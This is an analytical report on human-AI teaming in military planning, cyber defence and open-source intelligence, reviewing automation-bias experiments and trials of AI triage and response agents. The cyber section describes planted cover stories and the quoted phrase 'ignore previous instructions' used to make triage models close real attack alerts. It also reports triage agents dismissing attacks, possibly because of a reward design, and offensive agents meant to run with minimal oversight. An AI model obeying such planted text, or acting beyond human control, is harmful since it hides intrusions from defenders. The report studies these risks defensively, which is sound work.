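In 2025 the US Air Force ran a series of trials called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In the third trial, six companies and one Air Force team supplied software that drafts courses of action, which are sequences of steps for carrying out a commander's intent. The problems included attacking distant targets and moving aircraft to other bases. According to DVIDS, the US military's media service, the software produced plans in under a minute, and 97% of the plans from the best systems were viable and tactically valid. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met that standard.

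The announcement doesn't name the judges or define viability, so a reader can't tell whether experienced planners graded the plans or whether the graders knew which ones came from a machine. The figures come from Colonel John Ohlund, who led the team developing the capability. They also compare the best software with typical human performance. If the best human crew reached 80%, for example, the gap between the best software and the best crew would be much smaller.

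These figures compare people with machines, despite the word "teaming" in the name. *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026) describes personnel from the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom as competing against the tools. Operators also worked with the software, and one lieutenant called some of its outputs "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on. But the announcement doesn't give a viability rate for plans that operators built from those outputs, which is the figure needed to test the augmented model.

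The conditions may have favoured the machines. Ohlund's account, as reported in the Ukrainian news outlet UNIAN's *Может ли искусственный интеллект заменить генералов* ("Can artificial intelligence replace generals"), is that the organisers put the human participants under heavy stress and tight deadlines. People and software received the same 20-page brief, with the commander's intent and tables of missile and jammer characteristics. Some participants worked outside their specialism, and the youngest had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The report mixes up the trial's 97% and 90% figures, so its other details may be unreliable. Rushed officers in unfamiliar roles still represent wartime staff work fairly well, but their results are a poor measure of what expert planners can do.

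The volume of output also makes human review difficult. Collins reports that in an earlier trial two vendors' systems generated over 6,000 solutions to 20 problems in an hour, about 300 per problem. If 97% of them were valid, about 180 would be flawed. A person spending one minute on each solution would need 100 hours to look through them all. In practice, an officer reads only the few that the software ranks highest.

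Vaccaro and colleagues' results suggest that people may contribute most here by rewriting a machine's draft, since drafting is a creative task, and less by choosing among finished plans. A trial could test this by having judges grade plans written by people, plans written by software, and software drafts revised by people, without knowing where each came from. The trial should also include weather, which human operators had to add to the DASH scenarios by hand because of limits in the simulation.

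### How readily people give way

DASH measured what people and machines produce separately. Other researchers have measured what people do when a machine disagrees with them.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave an aircraft-identification task to 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person had 10 or 7 seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, an adviser then gave an opinion, and the person could keep or change their first answer. The researchers randomly varied whether they described the adviser as an AI or a human analyst, whether they said it had been tested extensively or was still in testing, and whether its advice was right.

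People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. Because the advice was random, it contradicted the first answer about half the time, so people switched to the adviser's answer in up to about 46% of disagreements. They switched most often for a human adviser described as well tested, but when the adviser was described as still in testing, they switched more often for an AI. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that the public may prefer an algorithm that is still being tested to a human analyst at the same stage.

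Some of this switching was reasonable rather than biased. In the practice rounds, with no time limit and a clear view, participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five, when guessing would have given 2.5. People who are nearly guessing have good reason to listen to an adviser who might be competent. The experiment shows how much advice influences people with little skill at the task, and trained analysts should have more reason to rely on their own judgment.

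Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, used a task that people could do unaided. In a simulated drone mission, participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, marked with symbols for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to recall whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and the participant answered again before choosing whether to fire a missile. The instructions reminded participants that mistakes could kill children. The robot had introduced itself as fallible and stressed that the decision was theirs.

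When the robot disagreed, people reversed their identification in 58.3% of cases in the first experiment, with 135 participants, and in 67.3% in the second, with 423. In the first experiment, their accuracy fell from 72.1% before they heard the robot to 53.8% when it disagreed. In the second, it fell from 65.0% to 41.3%, which is below chance. Decisions about the missile changed at similar rates. The robot's humanlike appearance made little difference. People reversed themselves in 65.1% of disagreements with a plain machine that showed its verdict in a text box, and in 67.9% of disagreements with an animated humanoid.

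When the robot agreed with people, they kept their answer and became about 16 percentage points more confident in it, although the agreement carried no information. In intelligence work, this may matter as much as the reversals. An analyst and a good detector agree on most cases, so the analyst's stated confidence will tend to rise in most of them. A commander who reads "high confidence" in the report may take it for a second opinion, independent of the detector's.

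Participants never learned whether they or the robot had been right, which is also normal in intelligence, so they could not discover that the advice was worthless. On average, they rated the robot as more capable at the task than themselves. Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that the task does not resemble real military procedures and that the experiments should be repeated with military, police or medical personnel.

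### Do soldiers behave differently?

The West Point experiment in *What is Human in Judgment?* comes close to such a repeat. It compared 236 cadets, who did the aircraft task in 2025, with 702 civilians from the earlier nine-country survey who were also aged 25 or under and had attended university. The cadets changed their answer in 14% of the rounds with advice, and the civilians in 23%. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than people, while clearly more civilians agreed than disagreed.

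The paper presents this as a sign that military education produces better-calibrated trust. That may be right, but the study design can't separate the effect of training from other differences between the cadets and the civilians. The cadets were much better at recognising aircraft, getting 77% of the practice rounds right against 52% for the civilians, so they had less reason to change their minds. They also knew more about AI to begin with, and the two surveys were three years apart.

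Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when they were told that the adviser had undergone extensive testing as when they were told it was still in testing. Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made hardly any difference. A military force would want its officers to trust well-tested advisers more, but this helps only if the testing is described accurately. In the experiment, the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right, yet it still increased the cadets' trust. An officer who relies on test reports can be misled by inaccurate reports, or by sound ones from a different theatre or season.

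Longer experience with a machine may not stop people deferring to it either. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, had 62 US military cadets work for three months in a command-post simulation with either a robot or a human assistant. Each cadet then chose, on a five-step scale, how to trade soldiers' lives against civilians' in an imagined war. After the assistant recommended minimising total deaths, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot changed their choice, as did 10 of the 21 with a human. The assistant then recommended protecting civilians, and 28 of those 30 cadets changed their choice again. No group answered a second time without advice, so some of the changes may come from being asked again. Cadets changed their first choice at nearly the same rate with a robot as with a human, which suggests that some apparent deference to machines is deference to any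 teammate who gives advice.

Surveys of more senior officers give a more cautious picture. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023, most of them aged between 36 and 55. Each officer rated their trust in nine descriptions of an AI-enabled technology used in a large war against an equal opponent, which varied at random in features such as purpose, precision, human control, casualties and regulation. On a scale from 0 to 1, trust averaged 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. Trust was higher for intelligence collection, at 0.68, than for strikes, and rose with some human control and with international regulation. In *Trust but verify*, Lushenko (2024) reports that service members overall question the merits of partnering with AI.

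Lushenko argues that these results contradict earlier claims that service members defer to machines uncritically. The survey can't settle that, because it measured stated trust in described systems, and people may act differently when they use one. Holbrook and colleagues' participants might also have said beforehand that a fallible robot's advice would never lead them to kill.

However, there is behavioural evidence of distrust. A study of algorithmic recommendations in military decisions, quoted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), found strong algorithm aversion, contrary to widespread fears of automation bias. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is good. The aversion was strongest where a strike risked high collateral damage.

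One possible explanation for the differing findings is that people resist a machine more when they can see the harm an error would do. Holbrook and colleagues' results partly fit this explanation, because participants were more reluctant to reverse an identification of civilians than one of enemies. If so, the greater danger in intelligence is in smaller judgements, such as labelling a building "barracks". The label hurts nobody at the time, so an analyst may accept it from the software with little thought. None of these experiments reproduces approval in wartime, where the volume of cases adds pressure.

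### Remedies for bias and distrust

Automation bias produces two kinds of error. A person may act on a wrong recommendation, or may fail to act because the system raised no alert. Horowitz and Kahn cite two accidents with Patriot air-defence missiles in 2003 that killed three people. The automated systems for telling friend from enemy failed, and established practice was to use the automatic settings by default. The bias grows as the system becomes more reliable. A review by Lyell and Coiera, cited in *What is Human in Judgment?*, found that people made more such errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy. Checking a reliable system less is partly a sensible use of time. If a detector is wrong once in 200 cases, an analyst has to check about 200 answers to find one mistake, and the long run of correct answers will make checking seem pointless.

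A common proposal is to have the person record a judgement before seeing the machine's. The security experiments suggest that this is not enough. Participants in Horowitz and Kahn's study and in Holbrook and colleagues' study all answered first, and many still changed their answers after seeing the advice. Those who had been right were less likely to change, so a first judgement does contain useful information, but random advice still badly reduced accuracy. Holbrook and colleagues propose stronger measures, such as requiring a period of thought before the advice appears or showing the advice only on request. They cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which such measures reduced overtrust, but its participants were planning healthy meals, not making security decisions.

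Recording the analyst's first judgement alongside the machine's answer, and the truth where it later emerges, also lets a unit calculate how many of the machine's errors its analysts correct and how many of its right answers they wrongly overrule. Instead of letting analysts resolve disagreements with the machine alone, the unit could send those cases to a colleague who sees both answers without knowing which came from the software. This would take a second analyst's time on every disagreement, and it needs its own trial before anyone relies on it.

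A display of the AI's uncertainty is the easiest remedy for engineers to add, but Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither this display nor explanations of the AI's answer made a significant difference across the experiments they collected. They advise researchers to focus instead on how the person and the AI divide the work and on their relative strength. An average can hide cases where displaying uncertainty helps, particularly if some of the displayed confidence was badly calibrated. *What is Human in Judgment?* cites research that the best designs make users verify the output themselves, and warns that explanations which are simplistic or hard to follow can increase misplaced trust. This favours giving an analyst who is checking a satellite image a button to open last week's picture of the same road, rather than a paragraph on why the software labelled a shape as a launcher.

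People can also cause deaths by rejecting correct advice. In 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. *What is Human in Judgment?* states that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. Explanations look more promising against this error. According to the study that Schneier quotes, they reduced aversion to the recommendations and led people to evaluate them more thoughtfully. But an explanation that makes people accept more advice improves decisions only if the advice is good. A force therefore can't reliably judge an interface by how often officers accept its recommendations, because that rate also rises when automation bias leads them to accept bad ones.

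Training is the remedy that armed forces control most directly, but Horowitz and Kahn's results suggest that a short introductory course could backfire by making sceptical recruits more likely to follow an AI's advice. People with the least knowledge and experience of AI switched their answer to follow it about 20% of the time. The rate was 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate what they know. Their finding is only a correlation, since nobody assigned participants a background in AI, and people who study computing may differ in other ways. The West Point results point the same way but are also correlational. An experiment that trained a random half of a unit and then compared how both halves handled wrong advice would be cheap and would give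 much better evidence.

People become complacent when a system is reliable, so training also has to continue on the job. One option is to insert cases with known answers into the analysts' queue, including some where the software is wrong, and tell each analyst afterwards how they did. Participants in Holbrook and colleagues' experiments never had such feedback, and they could not have learned from the task to distrust the robot.

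### Losing the picture and the skill

Bias and distrust affect a single answer. Two slower problems affect what the checker is capable of noticing at all.

The first is loss of situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is happening and what is likely to happen next. An analyst who reads every report from a border district knows that the trucks at the depot always leave on Tuesdays. If software reads the reports and passes on only six alerts, the analyst has fewer facts to judge the next one against. Wilson and colleagues trace this concern to aviation research. Automating the monitoring or control of a system sends the machine information that used to go to the person, who then performs badly when suddenly asked to take over.

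One answer from that research is management by consent, in which the automation proposes an action and waits for the pilot's agreement. This keeps the pilot involved and is close to the augmented model. But agreeing to a proposal requires less knowledge than forming one, and an analyst can consent to alerts all day without learning anything about the district. Giving analysts some unfiltered material to read would probably teach them more, but it would take up some of the time the software saved. Neither practice has yet been shown to improve intelligence judgements. Wilson and colleagues cite a 2022 article on government algorithms, in which Green argues that human oversight policies rest on an untested assumption that people can oversee the algorithms.

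The second problem is deskilling, the loss of an ability through lack of use. In *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) discuss the commander's *coup d'œil*, Clausewitz's term for the capacity to grasp a confused situation quickly and as a whole. They argue that commanders develop it through practice and that AI erodes it by replacing judgement with deference. They also warn that officers who all rely on similar models lose the variety of thinking that would let someone notice what the models miss. Their case is theoretical, and a sceptic could answer that staff officers have always drafted the commander's options.

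Experimental evidence suggests that people who work with an AI can pick up its errors as well as lose practice. In one of the experiments in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people classified images with the help of an AI that made systematic errors, and they kept making the same errors when they continued without it. If they had only needed time to get back into the task, their error rate should have fallen over the later trials, but it did not. The bias also spread to ambiguous images. The researchers suspect that participants had learned a wrong rule from the AI. A junior analyst who trains beside a detector that mistakes logging trucks for launchers may therefore learn to make the same mistake, and will then be no use as a check on the detector.

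The remedy is regular practice without the software, as pilots practise flying by hand, but on cases with known answers and with someone to go through the mistakes with the analyst. The experiment suggests that time away from the AI is not enough, because its participants did not recover on their own. Practice sessions also show how accurate the analysts are alone. A headquarters needs to compare that accuracy with the software's to judge whether its analysts are more like the people who looked at birds or the people who read hotel reviews.

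## Which model suits cyber threat detection?

Computer networks produce far more records than people can read, so software always does some of the work of detecting cyber threats on its own. An armed force still has to decide how much of the remaining work to automate, and the answer changes between the first alert and the final response.

### From network event to response

An event is one recorded action on a network, such as a login or a connection to a server. Detection software turns a small share of events into alerts. Analysts in a security operations centre, the team that monitors a network, then triage the alerts, closing the harmless ones and passing the rest on for investigation. Investigators work out how an intruder got in and what they reached. Someone then chooses a response, such as blocking an address, disconnecting a machine or restoring it from a clean copy.

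Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, measured how many events become alerts on a simulated network modelled on Google's published descriptions of its own. Each day, 422,509 events led to 4,732 suspicious signals and 85 alerts. Software had set aside more than 99% of the events before triage began, so even a centre where analysts check every alert is fully automated at the first stage. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, point out that mistakes at triage are hard to recover from because a closed alert may get no further review.

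Detectors mostly work by signature matching or anomaly detection. Signature matching compares events with patterns from known attacks. It is fast, and an analyst can see why an alert fired, but it misses attacks nobody has described yet. Schmitt and Koutroumpis (2025), in *Cyber Shadows*, describe malware that rewrites its own code so that old patterns no longer match. Anomaly detection learns what is normal for each user or machine and flags departures from it. It can catch a new kind of attack, or an employee who misuses legitimate access, but it also flags a clerk who works late and a server that has just received new software.

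AI agents built on large language models usually start work after a detector has raised an alert. The agent searches the network's records for evidence, such as whether other machines contacted the same server, and then closes the alert or passes it on. An agent that works this way can't find an attack that raised no alert.

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a network produces 1,000,000 events a day, of which 10 are malicious. A detector catches 99% of the malicious events and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the harmless ones. Each day it catches about 10 malicious events and raises about 1,000 false alarms, so only about 1% of its alerts are real. At ten minutes an alert, checking them all would take about 21 analysts a full eight-hour shift.

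If b is the base rate, d the share of malicious events that the detector catches and f its false-alarm rate, the share of alerts that are real is

bd / (bd + (1 − b)f)

Because the base rate b is only 0.00001 here, the false-alarm rate f largely determines what share of alerts are real. A perfect detection rate would raise that share from 0.98% to just 0.99%. For half of the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate must fall a hundredfold, to about 0.001%.

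| False-alarm rate | False alarms a day | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 9% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 50% |
| 0.0001% | 1 | 91% |

Axelsson (2000) made this argument with a similar example in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, and concluded that the false-alarm rate limits what a detector can achieve. Axelsson assumed that an operator could cope with half of all alarms being false. Studies of power stations and paper mills suggested that even this was generous. Axelsson used those studies because nobody had run such experiments in computer security.

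Published data on military systems are rarely enough for this calculation. FedTech's *TechNet Augusta* (2025) reports that a prototype of Panoptic Junction, the US Army's AI monitoring platform, had an 87% success rate at detecting malicious activity. By October 2026 an Army adviser put the rate at roughly 90%, according to The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents*. Neither report gives a false-alarm rate. On a network with 10 malicious events a day, a system with a 90% detection rate would catch nine, but those nine could be among 10 alerts or 10,000.

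A false-alarm rate measured on one network may not hold on another. Canale tested a program that classifies new software files from their raw bytes. It flagged 0.09% of harmless files built with programming tools represented in its training data, but 29.9% of those built with a set of tools missing from that data. A military unit that installs software from a new supplier could see a similar jump in false alarms.

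One way to reduce false alarms is to combine weak signals about the same person or machine before raising an alert. In the version that Canale recommends, each signal has a weight w, and it changes the running risk r to

1 − (1 − r)(1 − w)

The weight is the signal's score divided by 1 + n/10, where n is how many times a day the rule behind the signal fires. A signal that scores 0.8 from a rule that fires 30 times a day gets a weight of 0.2, and two such signals raise the risk from zero to only 0.36. If the second signal instead comes from a rule that fires once in ten days, its weight is 0.79 and the risk reaches 0.83, which is above the alert threshold of 0.7. The risk halves every six hours, so older signals count for less.

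Discounting common signals in this way cut false alarms from 290 to 30 a day, while the system still found 62% of the attacks. Signature matching alone found 73% but raised 4,640 false alarms a day. All these methods look better in the simulation than they would in practice, because the simulated attacks were so frequent. In one run with 73 attacks in a day and a half, 65 of 114 alerts were real. With a tenth as many attacks and the same number of false alarms, only about 12% of alerts would be real. Canale also tried the systems on 58 days of real login records, in which a team of testers had played the attackers. With a limit of ten false alarms a day, the systems found the testers' activity only once.

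### Hybrid triage

Tsegai and colleagues tested whether AI agents can triage alerts on their own. They replayed four days of recorded network activity and gave each agent the same 1,247 alerts, 225 of which came from an attack. The agents used five common designs, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and could search the records before closing or escalating an alert. The best design wrongly closed 40.4% of the attack alerts, and the worst closed 70.2%.

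The agents often treated an empty search as a sign that nothing was wrong. One design closed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches found no records, and 30.3% when they found some. Having the agent review its own answer did not help. In one design, the review corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 right ones wrong. A human checking a reliable machine can also introduce more errors than they fix.

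Tsegai and colleagues then built AIDA, a system in which one agent proposes a decision, another challenges it without seeing the first agent's reasoning, and a third makes the final decision. AIDA requires stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it. On the same alerts, it missed 3.1% of those from the attack and escalated 18.4% of all alerts to analysts. Only about 5% of the escalated alerts were harmless.

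These results are impressive, but they come from the same alerts on which earlier failures had guided the design, and 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two kinds of website scanning. Attack alerts also made up 18% of the total, far more than most centres see. If only 10 in 10,000 alerts were real, analysts would receive about 10 real alerts and 110 harmless ones at the same error rates, instead of all 10,000. That would still be a manageable day's work.

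A newer model does not remove the need for such safeguards. Canale used Google's Gemini 4 to triage alerts, and it cut false alarms from 32.7 to 3.3 a day. But it also closed every alert for 12 of the 39 attacks that the detector had found. An unsupervised filter that dismisses almost a third of detected attacks is unacceptable on a military network, however many false alarms it removes.

Canale's hybrid version uses a fixed rule to limit which alerts the model may close. Alerts with a risk of 0.9 or more, and some rare and severe signals, go straight to analysts. The model may close other alerts only when it reports a confidence of at least 0.9. In three simulated runs, the detector found 127 of 209 attacks, and 102 of those reached analysts regardless of the model's output. The model dismissed none of the other 25, and false alarms fell from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. In three further runs it dismissed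 four attacks, so the rule makes such losses less likely but does not prevent them.

This is the best-supported arrangement for triage, but it can't make up for a weak detector. The full system found 88% of attacks of the types its rules were tuned on, but only 17% of other types. Analysts therefore need time to search for intruders who have raised no alert, and the hours saved on triage could provide it.

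How developers train a triage model also matters. Canale trained a small one that gained 1 point for closing a harmless alert and lost 1 for closing an attack. Sending an alert for review earned 0.5 points if it was an attack and nothing if it was harmless. If p is the probability of an attack, closing earns 1 − 2p on average and review earns 0.5p, so closing scores higher whenever p is below 0.4. In the earlier laptop example, the cost rule allowed dismissal only below 0.0055. After this training, the model wrongly closed between 43% and 86% of attack alerts of unfamiliar types, up from 36%. Canale suspects that the reward caused the increase but could not confirm it.

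### What AI saves investigators

The augmented model suits investigation better, because someone has to piece together an account of the attack that others will act on. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes a study by Kramer and colleagues with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents. Summaries written by AI alone often left out critical details or added errors, while those that analysts wrote with AI could be easier to write and read better. The same paper cites a ten-month study of 45 analysts, who mainly used a language model to interpret technical data and polish their writing, and made the decisions themselves.

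The time saved is useful but modest. *From Hype to ROI* (2026) cites a randomised trial in which analysts with AI worked 22–26% faster, though experts were about 26% slower with it on a response task. It also cites records from live operations in which AI help was associated with about 30% less time to resolve an incident. Most available figures measure elapsed time and leave out the work of correcting the AI's mistakes. *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026) reports a far larger saving claimed by Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads the command. Eubank says an agent finished in two days work that took a support officer six months. The report gives no error rate and does not describe the task.

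The Army's published systems mostly follow the augmented model. *Speed as a Weapon* (Garrett, 2026) describes NimbusAI, which searches the Army's main store of network data and brings possible threats to a soldier, who assesses them and decides how to respond. Army Cyber Command is also training AI agents for jobs such as data engineer and network analyst. In October 2026, Eubank said all of this work still had a human in the loop (MeriTalk, *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks*, 2026). A governance board decides which tasks the agents may do unsupervised.

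### Automatic responses and their cost

Simple forms of fully automated response are already normal. Rice, Park and Kwasinski note in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (2026) that organisations use playbooks, fixed rules that disconnect or restore a machine when a signature matches. Researchers want to replace these rules with agents that learn through trial and error when to act, but Rice and colleagues know of no such agent in production.

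*A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the more realistic tests, run on a practice network of 37 virtual machines on a platform built by the Swedish Defence Research Agency. An automated attacker had two hours, while simulated staff sent emails and opened files in the background. The defender could cut a machine off from other parts of the network or switch it off. Each machine that the attacker controlled or the defender disabled added to a total penalty. The table shows average penalties with simulated staff present, where lower is better.

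| Defender | Damage from a wide-ranging attacker | Disruption from defence | Total | Total against a narrowly targeted attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 10,875 | 0 | 10,875 | 2,883 |
| Fixed rule | 2,050 | 10,107 | 12,157 | 9,525 |
| Learned agent | 1,815 | 12,456 | 14,270 | 13,205 |
| Learned agent trained with false alerts | 3,032 | 5,565 | 8,597 | 5,812 |
| Human operators | 1,806 | 1,069 | 2,875 | 2,956 |

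Against the wide-ranging attacker, people limited the damage as well as the most aggressive agent did and caused about a twelfth of the disruption. The agents' weakness was that false alerts led them to disable machines nobody had attacked. Against the targeted attacker, doing nothing scored better than using any of the agents. Only five people took part, and the scoring gave great weight to keeping machines running, so the exact ratios matter less than the pattern.

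The defenders also had no command to restore a machine, so a mistaken shutdown kept adding costs until the two hours were up. If each block had expired after 15 minutes unless an analyst renewed it, a mistake at the start would have cost about an eighth as much. But expiry would also unblock a real intruder if no analyst reviewed the block in time, so blocks that are about to expire should go to the top of the analysts' queue.

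Simulated contests are weaker evidence. In CAGE 4, a widely used contest, a team of software agents defends a fictional company network. Rice and colleagues found that the simulator silently discards orders to an agent that is still busy, but deducts a point anyway if the order was to restore a machine. The top two entries were 4.65 points apart, while the standard error of a typical score was about 6.3 points, so their order could easily be due to chance. Learned agents can also be brittle. *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) reports that in an earlier contest of the same series, a minor change made one agent's score up to 1,982% worse. A force should not give an agent control of a live network on the basis of its ranking in such a contest.

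### Responses that nobody can undo

Full automation fits responses that staff can reverse quickly and that do little harm in the meantime. Examples include blocking an outside address for an hour, disconnecting an office laptop, and making a user log in again. Software can also quarantine a suspicious file, since staff can recover it, but a person should decide whether to delete it.

The US Army is trying to build this distinction into Project Griffin, a pilot for AI agents that detect and respond to intrusions on its networks. The requirements include an automatic record of actions, a master kill switch and an undo function, according to SC Media's *Army seeks AI agents for cyber defense amid evolving threats*. A kill switch only stops further actions, so repairing earlier ones requires the undo function. MeriTalk's *Army Launches Project Gatekeeper to Speed Commercial Software Cyber Reviews*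 reports that in October 2026 the Army chose Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology for the pilot, worth $2.6 million in total. The Vanguard USA reports that the Army had not yet settled which actions the agents may take.

A human should decide whether to shut down a mission system, even when the shutdown is technically easy to reverse, because harm can occur while the system is off. If an air-defence radar is off for ten minutes, for example, an aircraft may pass undetected. The commander who depends on the system should make the decision, with advice from the cyber team, because the person deciding needs to know what the system is doing at that moment.

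Attribution, the judgement of who carried out an attack, should follow the augmented model. *Machine Learning for Intelligence* (Voutaz, 2025), written for the Swiss defence procurement office, lists attribution among the tasks machine learning could help with. Software can compare malicious code with earlier samples and find servers that several attacks have shared. But an intruder can copy another group's code or route an attack through a hijacked hospital server, and the real attacker may never be identified. Without confirmed cases, nobody can check how well the software's scores are calibrated. The deciding evidence may also come from a human source or an intercepted call that the network software cannot access.

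Counter-attack depends on attribution and carries further risks. Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026) describes ECHOTRIBBLE, an Army programme for agents that enter an enemy network, copy themselves to other devices, disable targets and then erase themselves. According to the project's page, the tool "must operate with minimal human oversight", and it is designed to report back to the Army as little as possible. A person could choose the first target but would have little chance to stop an agent that had spread to the wrong machine. Experts quoted in the report warn that such agents could pass through a water utility or a small business on the way to their target. Human approval of the launch is therefore not enough unless it also sets where the agent may go and when it must stop.

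### Does attack speed call for more automation?

The main argument against keeping people in these decisions is that they may respond too slowly to stop an attack. Rice and colleagues note that an intrusion can spread between machines in minutes. EIN Presswire's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* describes an exercise the US Army held with technology companies in April 2026, in which an enemy's AI attacked faster than human defenders could respond. The scenario was invented, so it is evidence of what the Army fears, though that fear is reasonable.

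Brian Hermann, who runs cyber acquisition at the US Defense Information Systems Agency, wants to automate 75–80% of defenders' routine work. In MeriTalk's *DISA Cyber Chief Sees AI Taking Over Up to 80% of Routine*, he describes a gradual path in which people first approve each response rule that AI writes, and later let some rules take effect immediately. Even the first step can involve more automation than it seems to, because if an analyst approves a rule once, software could then apply it to 5,000 connections that nobody has reviewed.

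Speed is a strong reason to automate containment. A block that takes effect within a second can stop an intruder from spreading while an analyst is still opening the alert. Once the machine is isolated, deciding what to do next is less urgent. Speed does little to justify automating attribution, because getting a wrong answer sooner doesn't help.

The hardest case is a fast attack on a mission system, where waiting for a commander could mean losing the system. The commander can make some decisions in advance, for example by authorising an automatic switch to a backup if malicious commands reach the main controller. This fully automates a narrow action, and staff should rehearse it with the real backup before relying on it.

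Researchers also found far more software flaws in 2026 than in earlier years, many of them by using AI. Attackers could exploit each flaw until someone fixes it, so the increase strengthens the case for automatic scanning, patching and temporary blocks on unpatched services. Because an update can break old equipment, software could install each patch on a few ordinary machines first and leave mission systems to their engineers. More flaws also mean more alerts, which is a reason to automate part of triage, but a triage model's mistakes would be just as harmful as before.

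### Attacks on the defending AI

Once software decides which alerts people see, attackers have a reason to target it. Canale found that crude instructions hidden in network data, such as "ignore previous instructions", rarely worked, but plausible cover stories worked much better. An attacker might name a malicious program to look like a health check, or write in a log that a team had authorised it for an urgent repair.

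In Canale's test, an attacking program wrote such a story, checked whether the triage model closed the alert, and tried again. Google's smaller Gemini model closed 19 of 46 attacks without any trick, and within eight attempts the attacker got it to close 56% of the rest. Gemini 4 was harder to fool, but it still closed 4 of 28 attacks without a trick and 17% of the others after one attempt. In the hybrid system, the attacker tried to hide seven attacks and failed each time, because each attack had raised another alert that the attacker could not influence. Seven attacks is a small sample, but the reason for the result is sound. A triage system should rely on several independent records, including some that an intruder can't write to.

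Poisoning happens earlier, when an intruder corrupts the data the detector learns from. Axelsson warned in 2000 that an intruder could teach an anomaly detector to accept illegitimate activity as normal. The intruder might send slightly more data out each night until a large transfer no longer looks unusual. Comparing current traffic with a fixed baseline from several months ago, as well as with last week's traffic, would expose the slow rise. The fixed baseline needs replacing occasionally as the network changes, and a person should first check the new one for signs of an intruder.

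Training triage models on past decisions can poison them in a similar way. If someone wrongly closed an alert about a real attack, that attack becomes an example of harmless activity, and the next model learns to close similar alerts. Developers should train only on closures that a second analyst has checked, or at least have a random sample checked.

Attackers can also exploit automatic blocking. An intruder who makes a supply server's traffic look suspicious may cause the software to disconnect the server. Capping the number of machines the software can disconnect in an hour, and listing machines it can never disconnect, would limit the damage.

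AI agents entered real outside systems during security tests in 2026, so a defending agent's permissions should be set by the network's access controls and not only by its instructions. The agent should hold no passwords for systems outside its task, and its kill switch should run on a machine it can't reach.

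## Which model suits open-source intelligence?

Analysts who work on open-source intelligence (OSINT) study what other people have chosen to publish, such as news articles, social media posts and photographs, whereas network defenders mostly study records that their own machines produce. US law defines OSINT as intelligence made from publicly available information to meet a specific intelligence need. *Open source intelligence and AI* (Ghioni, Taddeo and Floridi, 2023) cites estimates that OSINT makes up 70–90% of all intelligence material. During the Second World War, a US office listened to enemy radio broadcasts and translated them. Software now does much of this kind of work, and some of the more advanced tools need little or no supervision.

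There is more open-source material than any staff could read unaided. But publishers may be mistaken, copy one another or lie, and analysts often never learn which. Open-source intelligence therefore suits a hybrid model divided by stage, in which software gathers, translates and tags material on its own, but a person opens the original of every item on which a judgement depends.

### Who settles each task

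| Task | Model | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Fully automated | Chooses topics and sources beforehand; samples what the software discarded |
| Translation | Hybrid | Checks the passages that a report relies on |
| Entity extraction (tagging names, places and dates) | Hybrid | Confirms a name before it enters a report or a watch list |
| Search | Augmented | Asks the question and reads the passages behind the answer |
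| Summary | Augmented | Uses it to choose what to read, then opens the original |
| Geolocation (working out where a picture was taken) | Augmented | Compares the proposed place with other pictures of it |
| Source evaluation | Augmented | Judges who is behind a claim, and what they could have known |
| Final assessment | Augmented | Decides what happened, how likely it is and what else could explain it |

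Collection is the safest task to automate fully, because a wrongly collected post does little harm until someone uses it. Missing a source is the more serious error, and the public information missed before the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, shows how much that can matter.

Sorting the collected material is harder. Shafee and colleagues asked chatbots whether Twitter posts concerned cyber threats. *CyberThreat-Eval* (2026) reports that the best chatbot reached an F1 score of 0.94 out of 1. F1 combines the share of relevant posts found with the share of flagged posts that are relevant. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) reports that GPT4All, which an organisation can run on its own computers, reached 0.90. An intelligence service may find the slightly lower score worth accepting, because questions sent to an outside company's model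 could reveal what the service is looking for. *OSINT Clinic* (Mukhopadhyay, 2024) reports privacy concerns even among six students who used AI to assess the security of three small businesses.

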